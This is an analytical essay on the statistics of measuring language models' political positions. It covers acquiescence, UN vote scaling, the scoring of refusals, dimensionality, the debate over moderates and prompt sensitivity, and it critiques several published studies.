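Answers to well-chosen items may still not be about politics. A scaling model gives a position to any row of yeses and noes, including one from a respondent that agrees with everything, always picks the first option or answers at random. Random answers score as centrist on the Political Compass Test (PCT), and a habit of voting no looked slightly right-wing on the Swiss referendums. On a fitted scale, such a respondent's position depends on the items' parameters.

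### A term for yes-saying

Survey researchers use the word acquiescence for a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. One extra number per respondent, γ, adds this tendency to the formula:

Pr(yes) = logistic(βθ − α + γ)

A positive γ makes a yes answer more likely on every item, and a negative γ makes it less likely. Seo, Lim and colleagues use the same letter for an adjustment to a single vote. The table compares a conservative with a centrist yes-sayer on items where α is 0.

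| Respondent | θ | γ | Chance of a yes when yes is right-wing (β = 2) | Chance of a yes when yes is left-wing (β = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Yes-sayer | 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

If β were 2 on every item, we couldn't tell these two apart with any amount of data, because 2 × 1 + 0 equals 2 × 0 + 2. We can tell them apart if we add items on which yes is the left-wing answer, so that β is −2. The number inside the logistic function is 2θ + γ when yes is the right-wing answer and −2θ + γ when it is the left-wing answer. The average of these two numbers is γ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives θ.

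Items that all point the same way can separate γ from θ only if their βs differ, and even then the evidence is weak. Suppose β is 1.5 on half the items and 2.5 on the other half, and the respondent's position is at every item's cutpoint. Having to estimate γ as well as θ then leaves about a seventeenth of the information about θ that the same answers would give if γ were known. If yes is the left-wing answer on half the items in each group and the right-wing answer on the rest, estimating γ loses no information about θ.

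The sign of γ is hard to predict. People tend to agree, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found no such tendency in five models that answered questions about legal texts. Braun asked each question as a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", then as a yes-or-no question, and then as a question about whether the model disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whatever it means.

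The published counts better fit a different explanation, that the models tend to reject whatever claim the question contains. Mistral Small chose the first label 2,704 times out of 3,394. It gave the equivalent answer only 1,306 times when that answer was yes, and only 734 times when the question asked whether it disagreed and the equivalent answer was no. All five models gave the answer matching the first label less often under both wordings. This tendency would make γ negative, although questions about contracts may not predict how newer models answer political ones.

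*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested models as substitutes for survey respondents, using statements worded in both directions. The median general-purpose model was slightly more inclined to agree than people, by 0.21 standard deviations. Specialised "decision models" ranged from −0.27 to +3.54. Every model distinguished a statement from its reverse less sharply than people did, so a correction taken from human surveys would not work. Researchers have to estimate γ for each model, using items worded in both directions.

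The Political Compass Test (PCT) is too unbalanced for yes-saying to cancel out. Agreeing is the right-wing answer on 36 of its statements and the left-wing answer on only 20, according to the hand count in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*.

### Four models in the General Assembly

Yes-saying matters most when nearly every item is likely to get a yes. For *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Maxim Chupilkin gave four models the full text of 5,555 resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025, leaving out resolutions on which all voting countries made the same choice. Each model answered "support", "abstain" or "oppose" once per resolution, and Chupilkin added these answers to 841,403 votes by countries.

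The scaling model is ordinal, with abstention between yes and no. It is dynamic, so each country or language model has a separate position for every annual session. A prior discourages sudden jumps between sessions, and recurring resolutions keep the scale comparable over time. Positions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, with the United States on the positive side. Researchers usually interpret the scale as closeness to the US-led liberal order.

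Chupilkin compared the models with the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resolutions supported | 97.3% | 88.5% | 77.8% | 37.8% |
| Average position, 2001–2025 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Nearest permanent member, with distance | Russia, 0.25 | Russia, 0.14 | Russia, 0.18 | France, 0.41 |
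| Distance from the United States | 2.41 | 2.27 | 2.01 | 1.46 |
| Highest raw agreement | China, 0.89 | China, 0.85 | China, 0.84 | France, 0.66 |

For the twentieth century, the first three models are closest to China and DeepSeek is again closest to France. These positions are less reliable because the estimates for some early sessions did not stabilize.

Raw agreement gives full credit when two votes match, three-quarters when only one side abstains, and none when the votes are opposite. It favours China because China supported 84.8% of these resolutions over the whole period. A respondent that voted yes on every resolution would score at least 0.85 with China. Chupilkin makes the same point, and explains that the scaling model favours Russia because it gives more weight to the resolutions that divide countries.

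A measure that corrects for chance agreement places China very differently. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models vote as UN delegates on 5,602 roll calls up to 2012. It compared their votes with those of real delegations using Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement two respondents would reach by both saying yes often. All the models except Gemini disagreed with China more than chance would predict. The role, model versions and period differ from Chupilkin's, but the contrast is what we would expect if yes-saying produced the high raw agreement.

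### Does a place near Russia mean anything?

The scaling model accounts for how popular each resolution was, but it has no γ. Chupilkin counted 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both Beijing and Moscow supported. On those resolutions, a habit of saying yes moves a model away from the United States, and a habit of saying no moves it closer. Among the four models, the more resolutions a model supported, the further it is from the United States. This order could come from such habits or from a real difference in preferences.

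A more useful test is whether the models were especially likely to support the resolutions that the United States opposed. The second row of this table is each model's total minus the published counts.

| Share supported | GPT-5 | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,104 resolutions with the US against, China and Russia for | 96.1% | 83.4% | 65.2% | 36.1% |
| The other 3,451 resolutions | 98.1% | 91.6% | 85.5% | 38.9% |

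All four models were less likely to support resolutions that the United States opposed than to support the rest. GPT-5 supported 96.1% of them, but it supported nearly everything, so this is weak evidence that it opposes American policy. Claude Sonnet's support was 20 points lower on these resolutions than on the others. The comparison is imperfect, because the others include many that almost every country supported. A better test would use resolutions that the United States supported and Russia and China opposed. If a model supported those just as often, its answers would reflect a habit of saying yes rather than a political alignment.

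Calling the models "near Russia" also overstates what the scale can show. The published positions and distances put Russia at roughly 0.1, very close to the average of zero. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet are near the middle of the Assembly, and Russia is the permanent member closest to the middle. Many other members may be closer to the models than Russia is.

Chupilkin repeated the analysis with older data that included roll calls beyond those on adopted resolutions, and Russia and France remained the nearest permanent members. This doesn't rule out yes-saying, because the models were still asked only about adopted texts.

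Yes-saying could explain almost all of GPT-5's position, since GPT-5 withheld support from only about 150 resolutions. DeepSeek may instead tend to say no. It opposed 44.8% of the resolutions and supported the two groups at almost the same rate, so its place near France may have little to do with French policy. Gemini and Claude Sonnet distinguished more between resolutions, so their positions are probably more informative.

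Chupilkin suggests another explanation, that the models endorse the principles in the texts and overlook the diplomacy around them. All four supported a resolution on the right to food that passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. A model that supported it because hunger is bad would be responding to the content rather than saying yes out of habit. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the models about defeated proposals, or about texts rewritten to reject the original's main demand. They could also include in the scaling an imaginary country that always votes yes. If it had the same estimated position as GPT-5, that position would reflect little beyond GPT-5's support rate.

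### When a central score means missing signal

A respondent that answers at random lands near the average cutpoint of the items. If one item has its cutpoint at −0.5, like the tax cut, and another at 0.5, like the spending freeze, that average is 0, the centre. The standard error doesn't show that the answers were random, because the usual formula calculates it from the items and the estimated position. Random answers to about 130 items like the tax cut would produce a central position with a standard error of 0.1, the same as for a genuine moderate.

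Items with extreme cutpoints can distinguish a moderate model from one that answers at random. If an item's discrimination β is 2 and its cutpoint is at 2, a moderate model at 0 answers no 98% of the time, while a random one answers no half the time. A study that reports a central score should therefore also report how many of the model's answers that score predicts correctly.

Aldahoul and colleagues provide a rough version of this check. They coded each model's vote as +1 if it matched the Republican majority and −1 if it matched the Democratic majority, then calculated the variance. Always siding with one party gives a variance of 0, and siding with each equally often gives 1. The median variance was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on Supreme Court cases, where the two sides were the justices appointed by each party.

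The models' votes were split almost evenly on the court cases but not on the bills, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe both splits as essentially even. If p is the share of votes with one party, the variance is 4p(1 − p), so the variance of 0.99 for the court cases corresponds to a split of 55 to 45, and the 0.66 for the bills to 79 to 21. On the voter survey, which was coded by conservative and liberal answers, the average variance was 0.60, or about 82 to 18. The votes on bills were therefore almost as lopsided as the survey answers, although bills that both parties supported make the figure hard to interpret. A moderate score among the justices is much more likely to mean that the cases contained no political signal for the models to respond to.

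Content-free answers can also produce an extreme score. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, was one of the most liberal on the congressional scale, but one of the most Republican-leaning by simple agreement with members of one recent Congress. Neither result is good evidence of its politics, because its votes on bills depended on the order of the answer options. When the researchers shuffled the options, its votes on the same bills agreed slightly less often than expected by chance (κ = −0.10). Its answers to court cases were stable (κ = 0.96), so its liberal position among the justices must have another cause.

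The base version of Mistral Nemo was an even clearer case. It chose "support" on every survey question when that option came first and "oppose" when the order was reversed. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded the model rather than average the two orders, which would have made it look perfectly balanced.

### Scoring a refusal

When a model declines to answer an item, the analyst must decide how to record the refusal. Dropping the item treats it as one the model never saw, while midpoint scoring counts the refusal as half a yes. Suppose yes is the right-wing answer on every item, β is 2 and the cutpoint is 0.

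| True position and pattern of refusal | Estimate if refusals are dropped | Estimate if refusals count as half a yes |
|---|---|---|
| At −1, refuses half the items at random | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| At 0, refuses half the items it would have answered yes | −0.35 | −0.26 |

Dropping refusals works when they are unrelated to the answers the model would have given. Scoring them at the midpoint makes a left-wing model look more moderate than it is. Midpoint scoring does a little better in the second row, but only because the true position there is the midpoint.

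*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports its results under both rules. It justifies the midpoint by arguing that someone who reads a both-sides answer comes away with the middle position. The midpoint is a reasonable measure of what a user receives, but it doesn't show which answer the model would have chosen. The study also calculates Lee bounds, which give a range of results that uneven refusal could have produced.

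A third option is to treat a refusal as an abstention in the ordinal model, which pulls a language model that declines every political question toward the centre. Refusals and abstentions can also be hard to tell apart. Chupilkin accepted only the three permitted words as answers, so some of Claude Sonnet's abstentions, which made up 18.7% of its votes, may have reflected a reluctance to take sides.

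### Why uneven refusals distort the estimate

Leaving out refusals can bias a model's estimated position when a single left-right scale doesn't explain all its answers. For example, a model that would give left-wing answers on taxes and right-wing answers on immigration will look consistently left-wing if it refuses to discuss immigration. If one scale did explain all its answers, refusing a whole topic would only make the estimate less certain. The bias is worse if the model refuses only when its answer would fall on one side.

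A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how much its refusals will distort a comparison. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which is unrelated to the parliamentary benchmark PoliBias, used pairs of prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused at similar rates, 21.1% and 22.2%, but GPT-OSS refused only one side of a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen.

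*Clash of Languages* (2026) asked models to write texts for, against or neutral on 14 topics. Refusals were rare, but every model with more than one confirmed refusal declined the "against" side more often. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that before the 2024 US election, Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict Kamala Harris's favourability but not Donald Trump's. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that an analysis can't detect such differences if it filters out refusals before scoring.

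Removing an item for all respondents keeps the comparison fair but changes the questionnaire. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded every survey question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people skipped most often, one about their own left-right position and one about whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The remaining questions are less sensitive and may also be less politically revealing.

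Excluding models that refuse often can remove different models under different prompts, because refusal rates depend on the prompt. Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the Swiss voting-advice questions. On the referendums, Gemini's refusal rate in German fell from 98% with the short summary to 13% with the full context. Grok refused 50–73% of the longer French versions but 22–27% of the longer German ones. In the voter survey of Aldahoul and colleagues, models gave usable answers to 87% of items on average under reworded voter prompts, and to 74% when told to answer as a language model.

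### Modelling avoidance separately

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, estimated avoidance and political lean in two stages. They wrote 105 statements about US economic and social issues and coded 53 of them as left-wing, so a habit of agreeing would have little effect on the overall lean. One of the 53 says that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful, which sounds more conservative than liberal. A fitted scale can correct such a mistake by estimating the sign of each item's β from the answers.

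The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on liberal texts and another on conservative texts, and did the same with the small Llama 3.2 1B. These four slanted models served as reference points for the two originals. All six models responded to every statement 105 times in free text, and another model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

The first stage estimates how likely a model is to avoid a statement. In the notation used here, it is

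Pr(avoids) = logistic(βφ − α)

where φ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements, and α and β describe how each statement relates to that tendency. The second stage drops the avoided statements and places the other responses on a left-right scale. Each statement has separate thresholds between its levels of agreement, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" can count for more on some statements than on others.

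| Share of responses that avoided the statement | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

In the second stage, both original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid taking sides, and that earlier studies exaggerated the models' bias by forcing them to answer.

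There is strong evidence of avoidance, at least for these two old models, but much weaker evidence that they are balanced when they do answer. GPT-3.5's lean is estimated from about 8 of the 105 statements in each run, probably the least controversial ones. The scale includes no people, so its middle is halfway between two fine-tuned versions, which is politically central only if both are equally far from the centre. The 630 responses to each statement also come from just six models, so the item estimates look more certain than they are.

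Even with separate stages, the second stage drops refusals, so one-sided refusals remain a problem. A more complete statistical model would let the chance of a refusal depend on the answer the language model would have given. Refusals don't reveal that answer, so researchers need other evidence, such as the language model's response to a prompt it doesn't refuse. Gemini did respond when given the full referendum booklet, although the extra text may also have changed its vote.

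If no prompt stops the refusals, an analyst can calculate the position twice, first counting every refusal as a left-wing answer and then as a right-wing one. For example, if every item has a β of 2 and a cutpoint of 0, and the model's actual answers split evenly between left and right, refusing 5 of 100 items gives estimates of −0.05 and 0.05. Answering only 8 of 105, as GPT-3.5 did on average, gives −1.6 and 1.6.

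## One dimension or several

Even a model that answers every question can be hard to describe with one number. Like the Southern Democrats of the New Deal, it may score near the middle of a left-right scale without holding moderate views on any issue. A single position is a good summary only when a respondent's answers on one issue help to predict their answers on the others.

### How many dimensions a set of answers needs

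Principal components analysis offers a quick check by showing how much of the variation in the answers each dimension, or component, accounts for. If the answers to 46 questions were unrelated, each component would account for roughly 2%. In the voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, the first component accounts for 32%. The answers clearly have something in common, but the first component leaves most of the variation unexplained.

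A share of 32% is weaker evidence against a single dimension than it looks, because even perfectly one-dimensional votes don't reach 100%. The five imaginary legislators, Ash to Ellis, fit on a line without error, yet the first component accounts for only 62.5% of the variation in their four votes. This is because the method relates votes to positions with a straight line, whereas an error-free vote switches abruptly from no to yes at its cutpoint. With many such votes, and cutpoints spaced evenly across the respondents, the share falls to about 50%. Part of the survey's unexplained 68% therefore comes from the method. The rest is a mixture of careless answers and views that further dimensions might capture.

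Analysts of Congress more often count how many votes a scale predicts correctly. Across the history of Congress, one dimension predicts 83% of votes and two dimensions predict 85%, according to Everson and colleagues. These figures should be compared with a baseline, because guessing that everyone votes with the majority already predicts most of the individual votes correctly when a roll call is lopsided. If that guess were correct 65% of the time overall, the first dimension would remove about half of its errors and the second would remove only another 6%.

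Adding a dimension never worsens the fit to the answers used to estimate it, even if the dimension captures only noise. A stricter test is to hold out some of the answers, fit the scale to the rest and predict the ones held out. A dimension that captures only noise will not improve those predictions and may make them worse.

### Why Congress fits on a line and voters don't

Party leaders in Congress need majorities, so members who agree on taxes also end up voting together on guns and energy. In Aldahoul and colleagues' data, the median member voted with their party's majority about 95% of the time. As late as 1991, a House vote on handgun waiting periods split both parties, but Keith Poole concluded in 2017 that a single dimension had fitted congressional votes best since 1987.

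Language models' positions on the second congressional dimension may therefore be unreliable. If recent votes barely determine that dimension, adding models to the fit could turn it into a measure of whatever separates models from people, such as a tendency to answer yes. Most of the models do lie outside the range of the Republican members on that dimension. Estimating the dimensions from the members' votes alone, then placing the models on them, would show whether including the models in the fit produced the gap.

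Voters have no party leaders to keep their answers consistent. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse called the strength of the correlations between people's views on different issues "constraint", and argued that few Americans' views followed a single liberal-conservative line. Later estimates cited in *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025) support his argument. One dimension accounts for about 30% of the variation in the opinions people express, and about 25% of the variation that persists when the same people answer again. The second estimate suggests that careless answers are not the main reason one dimension fits voters badly, because many people have lasting views that don't follow it.

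### Testing a model's own structure

A scale fitted on people's answers can identify the human position that best matches a model's answers, but it can't show that the model's answers have the same structure as people's. A dimension is a pattern across many respondents, and one model answering each question once provides data for only one respondent.

One test is whether models' positions on different issues are correlated, as voters' positions are. Voters who give conservative answers on guns tend to give conservative answers on abortion. Aldahoul and colleagues publish positions on both issues for 39 models, and the correlation between them works out at −0.07, close to zero. With so few models, many from the same developers, a modest correlation could still exist. But there is no sign that the dimension found among humans explains how models differ from one another on these two issues,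 although it does capture the lean they share.

Testing a single model takes repeated questions. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking people the same questions in several rounds, and give a model for the results. In the notation used here, a respondent's support for item j in round t is

β<sub>j</sub>θ − α<sub>j</sub> + ν<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>jt</sub>

where ν is a lasting departure from what the respondent's position predicts, and ε changes from round to round. A single round can't separate the two. For a language model, different wordings can take the place of rounds. Repeating an identical prompt would not work, because researchers often remove most of the randomness from a model's output, as Aldahoul and colleagues did.

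Suppose a model's position implies a 12% chance of supporting easier concealed-carry permits, but it supports them in 18 of 20 wordings. The model then has a stable view that its position doesn't predict, so ν is large. If it supports them in only half of the wordings, ε probably matters more, and the model may have no stable view. A related test is to estimate the model's position without any gun questions and then use that position to predict its answers to them.

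In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 10,000 left-leaning and right-leaning statements on economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues. For each kind of issue, they searched the internal activations of each of eight open models for a direction that separates left from right. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with left-leaning statements about civil liberty, which a single left-right axis would not predict. But the researchers chose the four kinds of issue in advance, so separating them doesn't show that four is the right number. A model can also distinguish between political statements without its answers to questions varying along the same dimensions.

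### The dispute over moderates

Political scientists disagree about what a middle score means even for people. It can come from centrist views on most issues, from having no real opinions, or from strong views that offset one another. David Broockman argued in 2016 that offsetting views are common. On a typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than either party's. Voters with a mix of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to support such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives.

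An earlier article also called *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 285,485 responses to the CES between 2010 and 2018 and reached a different conclusion. Its mixture model assumes three types of respondent and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type.

| Type | Chance of a yes on item j | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | logistic(β<sub>j</sub>θ − α<sub>j</sub>) | 72.8% |
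| Idiosyncratic | λ<sub>j</sub>, the same for everyone of this type | 20.7% |
| Inattentive | 50% | 6.5% |

Three of their questions show how a pattern of answers can reveal a respondent's type. In their surveys, 85% of people gave the conservative answer on long sentences for repeat offenders, 50% on repealing Barack Obama's health care law and 18% on making abortion illegal. Someone who is conservative only on sentencing fits a left-right scale, because that is the most common conservative answer. Someone who is conservative only on abortion doesn't fit, even though both people gave one conservative answer out of three.

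Near the centre of the scale, the average probability that a respondent was spatial was above one half for most positions. Fowler and colleagues conclude that many apparent moderates are real centrists. As a check, they examined two minimum-wage questions from a survey with 133 policy questions. The people they had classified as spatial moderates were the most likely to reject both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15.

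Broockman and Lauderdale object that the idiosyncratic type is too narrow because everyone in it shares the same λ for each item. It can describe one group with unusual views, such as libertarians, but not their opposites at the same time. Geometrically, the spatial type is a line and the idiosyncratic type is a point, and most people who fit neither type will be closer to the line.

One test of the mixture model used simulated voters who answered five questions on each of 15 issues. In one group of 5,000, voters' views on each issue were unrelated to their views on the others. The model still classified 75% of them as spatial, and 44% as spatial moderates. Among simulated voters whose views did follow a single dimension, it classified only 18% as moderates. The method therefore tends to misclassify people with mixed views as centrists.

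The objection is convincing against the 72.8% figure, but it doesn't show that real centrists are rare. The minimum-wage result suggests that the group classified as moderate contains many of them. A single yes-or-no question can't identify a centrist on an issue, because a person who opposes a $15 minimum wage may want $12 or no minimum wage at all. Distinguishing the two takes several questions about the same issue.

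### How consistent the models' answers are

Aldahoul and colleagues bring this debate to language models by comparing how mixed the answers to the 46 CES questions were, using the same variance measure as for bills and court cases. The variance averaged 0.60 for the models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and was 0.79 for the median voter, so they describe the models as about as consistent as strong partisans. In their abstract, they instead liken the models to moderate voters whose strong views offset one another. That doesn't fit the survey results well, because the models' answers were neither moderate nor as mixed as the median voter's.

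The variance adds no information beyond the lean, because it depends only on how the answers split between conservative and liberal. The median voter's variance of 0.79 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27, compared with 82 to 18 for the models. Any respondent with a strong lean must have a low variance, and a centrist will have a high one if the items' cutpoints lie on both sides of the centre, however well the answers fit the scale. The person who is conservative only on sentencing and the person who is conservative only on abortion both have a variance of 0.89.

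A second measure of inconsistency in the study has a similar problem. Aldahoul and colleagues fitted an item response model and used 1/SE, the inverse of the standard error of the estimated position θ. Strong partisans scored about 4.5, weak partisans 5.4 and the median voter 5.6. But the standard error depends on the items and on θ, not on how well the answers fit the scale. The researchers note that these items are most informative in the middle of the scale, so voters there would have a high 1/SE even if their answers fitted the scale perfectly.

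Missing answers distort the measure further. If a voter with a score of 5.6 skipped half of the items, and the skipped items were as informative as the rest, the score would fall to about 4.0. The voter would then look more consistent than a strong partisan only because they answered fewer items.

A better measure would compare each answer with the one the respondent's position predicts. For an otherwise liberal respondent, a conservative answer would count heavily on abortion but hardly at all on sentencing. Researchers could then match each model with voters at the same position and check whether the model or the voters give more unexpected answers.

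### Positions issue by issue

Aldahoul and colleagues also scaled each issue separately. On these scales, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. The table gives the 2022 results for four models. The bottom row is the simple average of the eight scores.

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
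| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.65 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

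GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue, so a single score describes it well. Phi 3.5 MoE is the clearest case of offsetting views. Its average almost matches the median voter's, but it is well to the left of strong Democrats on climate and well to the right of strong Republicans on policing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet also averages close to the median voter, but its scores on individual issues range from −0.24 to 1.05.

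The median voter's scores look steady partly because they are the middle scores on eight separate issues rather than one person's scores. A real voter in the centre might vary as much across issues as Phi does. Comparing each model with individual voters who have a similar average would be fairer.

Across all models and issues in the 2022 and 2024 surveys, roughly half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican. Most models are to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most are between the two parties' strong supporters. The models as a group therefore lean left, unlike moderates whose left-wing and right-wing views offset each other, but some models depart sharply from that lean on particular issues.

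A model can be to the left of the average strong Democrat and still give the same answers as most strong Democrats. Suppose strong Democrats give the liberal answer to each of four questions 90% of the time, and their answers are independent. They average 3.6 liberal answers, so a model that gives all four is to the left of that average, but 66% of strong Democrats also give all four. Something like this probably happened on health care, which had only four questions and on which 32 of the 39 models have the same score of −0.21.

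### Before and after post-training

Post-training moved the three model families that Aldahoul and colleagues compared toward the Democrats and also made the models' answers less mixed. The researchers took each model's most common answer to each question over ten runs, half of them with the answer options reversed. The percentages below exclude unanswered questions. The published figures are up to four points lower, apparently because they count those questions in the total.

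| Model family | Variance, base | Variance, tuned | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 41% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 47% | 20% |

Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model's expressed ideology more coherent, though they call this analysis exploratory. The lower variances follow directly from the smaller share of conservative answers, so they don't establish greater coherence.

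The base models may also have had little political content to organise. Tossing a coin for every question would produce a split at least as uneven as Falcon's about a third of the time, and Qwen's was even closer to half and half. At least 85% of their answers stayed the same when the options were swapped, so they were not random. But a model can give stable answers for reasons unrelated to politics, such as the wording of a proposal. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, so the tuned versions may simply have been better at playing a voter.

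Checking which questions the base models answered conservatively would help to separate these explanations. If they were mainly questions that most voters also answer conservatively, such as those about long sentences for repeat offenders, the base models already had some of the structure found in human answers. If the conservative answers were scattered across questions regardless of how most voters answer them, and came to follow the human pattern only after post-training, the researchers' explanation would be much stronger.

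### When one number is enough

One overall position is enough to compare the general lean of models and voters, as long as it predicts a model's hidden answers about as well as it predicts those of people at the same position. It is also enough for a model like GPT-4o, whose positions on separate issues all lean the same way.

Researchers need a model's positions on individual issues before they can call it moderate based on a central score, or make claims about where it stands on a particular subject. Aldahoul and colleagues chose models separately for each topic in their persuasion experiment. They used Claude 4.6 Sonnet as a conservative-leaning model on gun control, even though its overall position among voters is on the Democratic side.

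Profiles require more questions per issue than the CES includes, which was between four and eight in 2022. Even if six questions all had a β of 2 and a cutpoint at the model's position, the standard error would be about 0.4, on a scale where the standard deviation among people is 1. Two issues would have to differ by more than one standard deviation before the difference was clear. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take 25 such questions per issue. A language model can easily answer that many, but people have to answer them too if the scale is to describe human politics. The 133-question survey that Fowler and colleagues used had 1,300 respondents and could have covered about five issues at 25 questions each.

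## Stability across prompts, roles, languages and versions

Asking a language model 25 questions about an issue instead of six makes its estimated position more precise. But if all 25 come with the same prompt, adding questions won't remove any effect that prompt has on the estimate. This kind of error shifted GPT-3.5's score by three points between equivalent wordings of the Political Compass Test (PCT).

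### Three parts of a measured position

We can write the position of model m under prompt p as

a<sub>m</sub> + b<sub>p</sub> + c<sub>mp</sub>

Here a is the model's average position across prompts, b is the prompt's effect shared by every model, and c is the further shift specific to that model and prompt. The table shows three imaginary models under prompt A and two ways prompt B might move them.

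| Model | Prompt A | Prompt B, shared shift only | Prompt B, shared and particular shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Y | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With only a shared shift, all three models move right by 0.5. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same, but Z crosses from the left of zero to the right. In the last column the average shift is still 0.5, but X moves by 1.0 and Y doesn't move, so Y replaces X as furthest left.

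If a prompt shifts every model's score by the same amount, the ranking of models given that prompt doesn't change. But the shift does affect estimates of how far a model is from the median voter, and comparisons with scores from a study that used a different prompt.

Particular shifts do affect rankings, and averaging over several prompts reduces them. If V<sub>a</sub> is the variance between the models' averages and V<sub>c</sub> is the variance of the particular shifts, the reliability of a ranking based on n prompts is

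V<sub>a</sub> / (V<sub>a</sub> + V<sub>c</sub>/n)

If the two variances are equal, one prompt gives a reliability of 0.5, so the models' scores under two randomly chosen prompts would correlate at 0.5. With ten prompts, reliability rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. For absolute positions, the variance of the shared shifts also counts as error. If it is as large as each of the other two, reliability is 0.33 with one prompt and 0.83 with ten.

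Reliability also depends on how different the models are. If V<sub>a</sub> is only a quarter of V<sub>c</sub>, one prompt gives a reliability of 0.2 and ten give 0.71. A set of leading models with similar politics therefore needs more prompts than a mixed set. The formula covers only prompts like the ones tested, so testing ten English paraphrases doesn't show how the models would answer in French.

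### Three hundred versions of the same test

*Navigating the digital spectrum* gave the PCT to eight open models, four from the Gemma 3 family and four from Qwen 3, in 14 languages. The researchers also varied the introduction, the instruction, the answer labels, the order of the options and whether the question or the options came first. Together with the persona descriptions, these variations allowed 134,400 possible prompts, so the researchers sampled 300 for each model and condition, spread evenly over the choices for each factor. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer, which avoids the randomness of sampling a single answer.

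Language was one of the strongest factors, often moving scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to +10. The instruction wording and answer format also affected scores substantially. The order of question and options mattered less than language, and storing the model's parameters at lower numerical precision mattered least.

Scores also shifted in an English-only experiment in which each model wrote a free-text answer and then chose the option that best matched it. In ordinary chat, scores were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than when the models chose directly, although neither shift was clearly different from zero. When the Qwen models reasoned at length first, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points in the same directions. These comparisons use only 12 matching prompts per model.

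The team had many more matched prompts for comparing Qwen's chat answers with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning moved the economic score 0.33 points to the left on average. It also typically cut the spread of scores across prompts by 44% on the social axis and 15% on the economic axis. Because reasoning shifted the scores as well as making them more consistent, consistency alone is a poor reason to prefer one way of asking. The two modes also used different settings for randomness and length, which may account for some of the difference.

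Removing randomness from the output can make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%. If it always returns its most likely answer, it will say "agree" every time, but a trivial change of wording can flip the answer. As randomness decreased in the four largest models, the total variation in scores stayed roughly flat, but more of it came from differences between prompts.

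### Why another study found almost no effect of wording

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these results. They gave seven models the PCT and two similar questionnaires with ten different opening phrases, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". On the five scales they report, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, and differences between opening phrases accounted for less than 2%.

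Their ten prompts were much more alike. All were in English, described the task as a standardised survey, listed the options in the same order and required the same answer format. The seven models were quite different, with six scoring as left-libertarian on the PCT and one on the economic right. This spread increases the share of variance that comes from the model.

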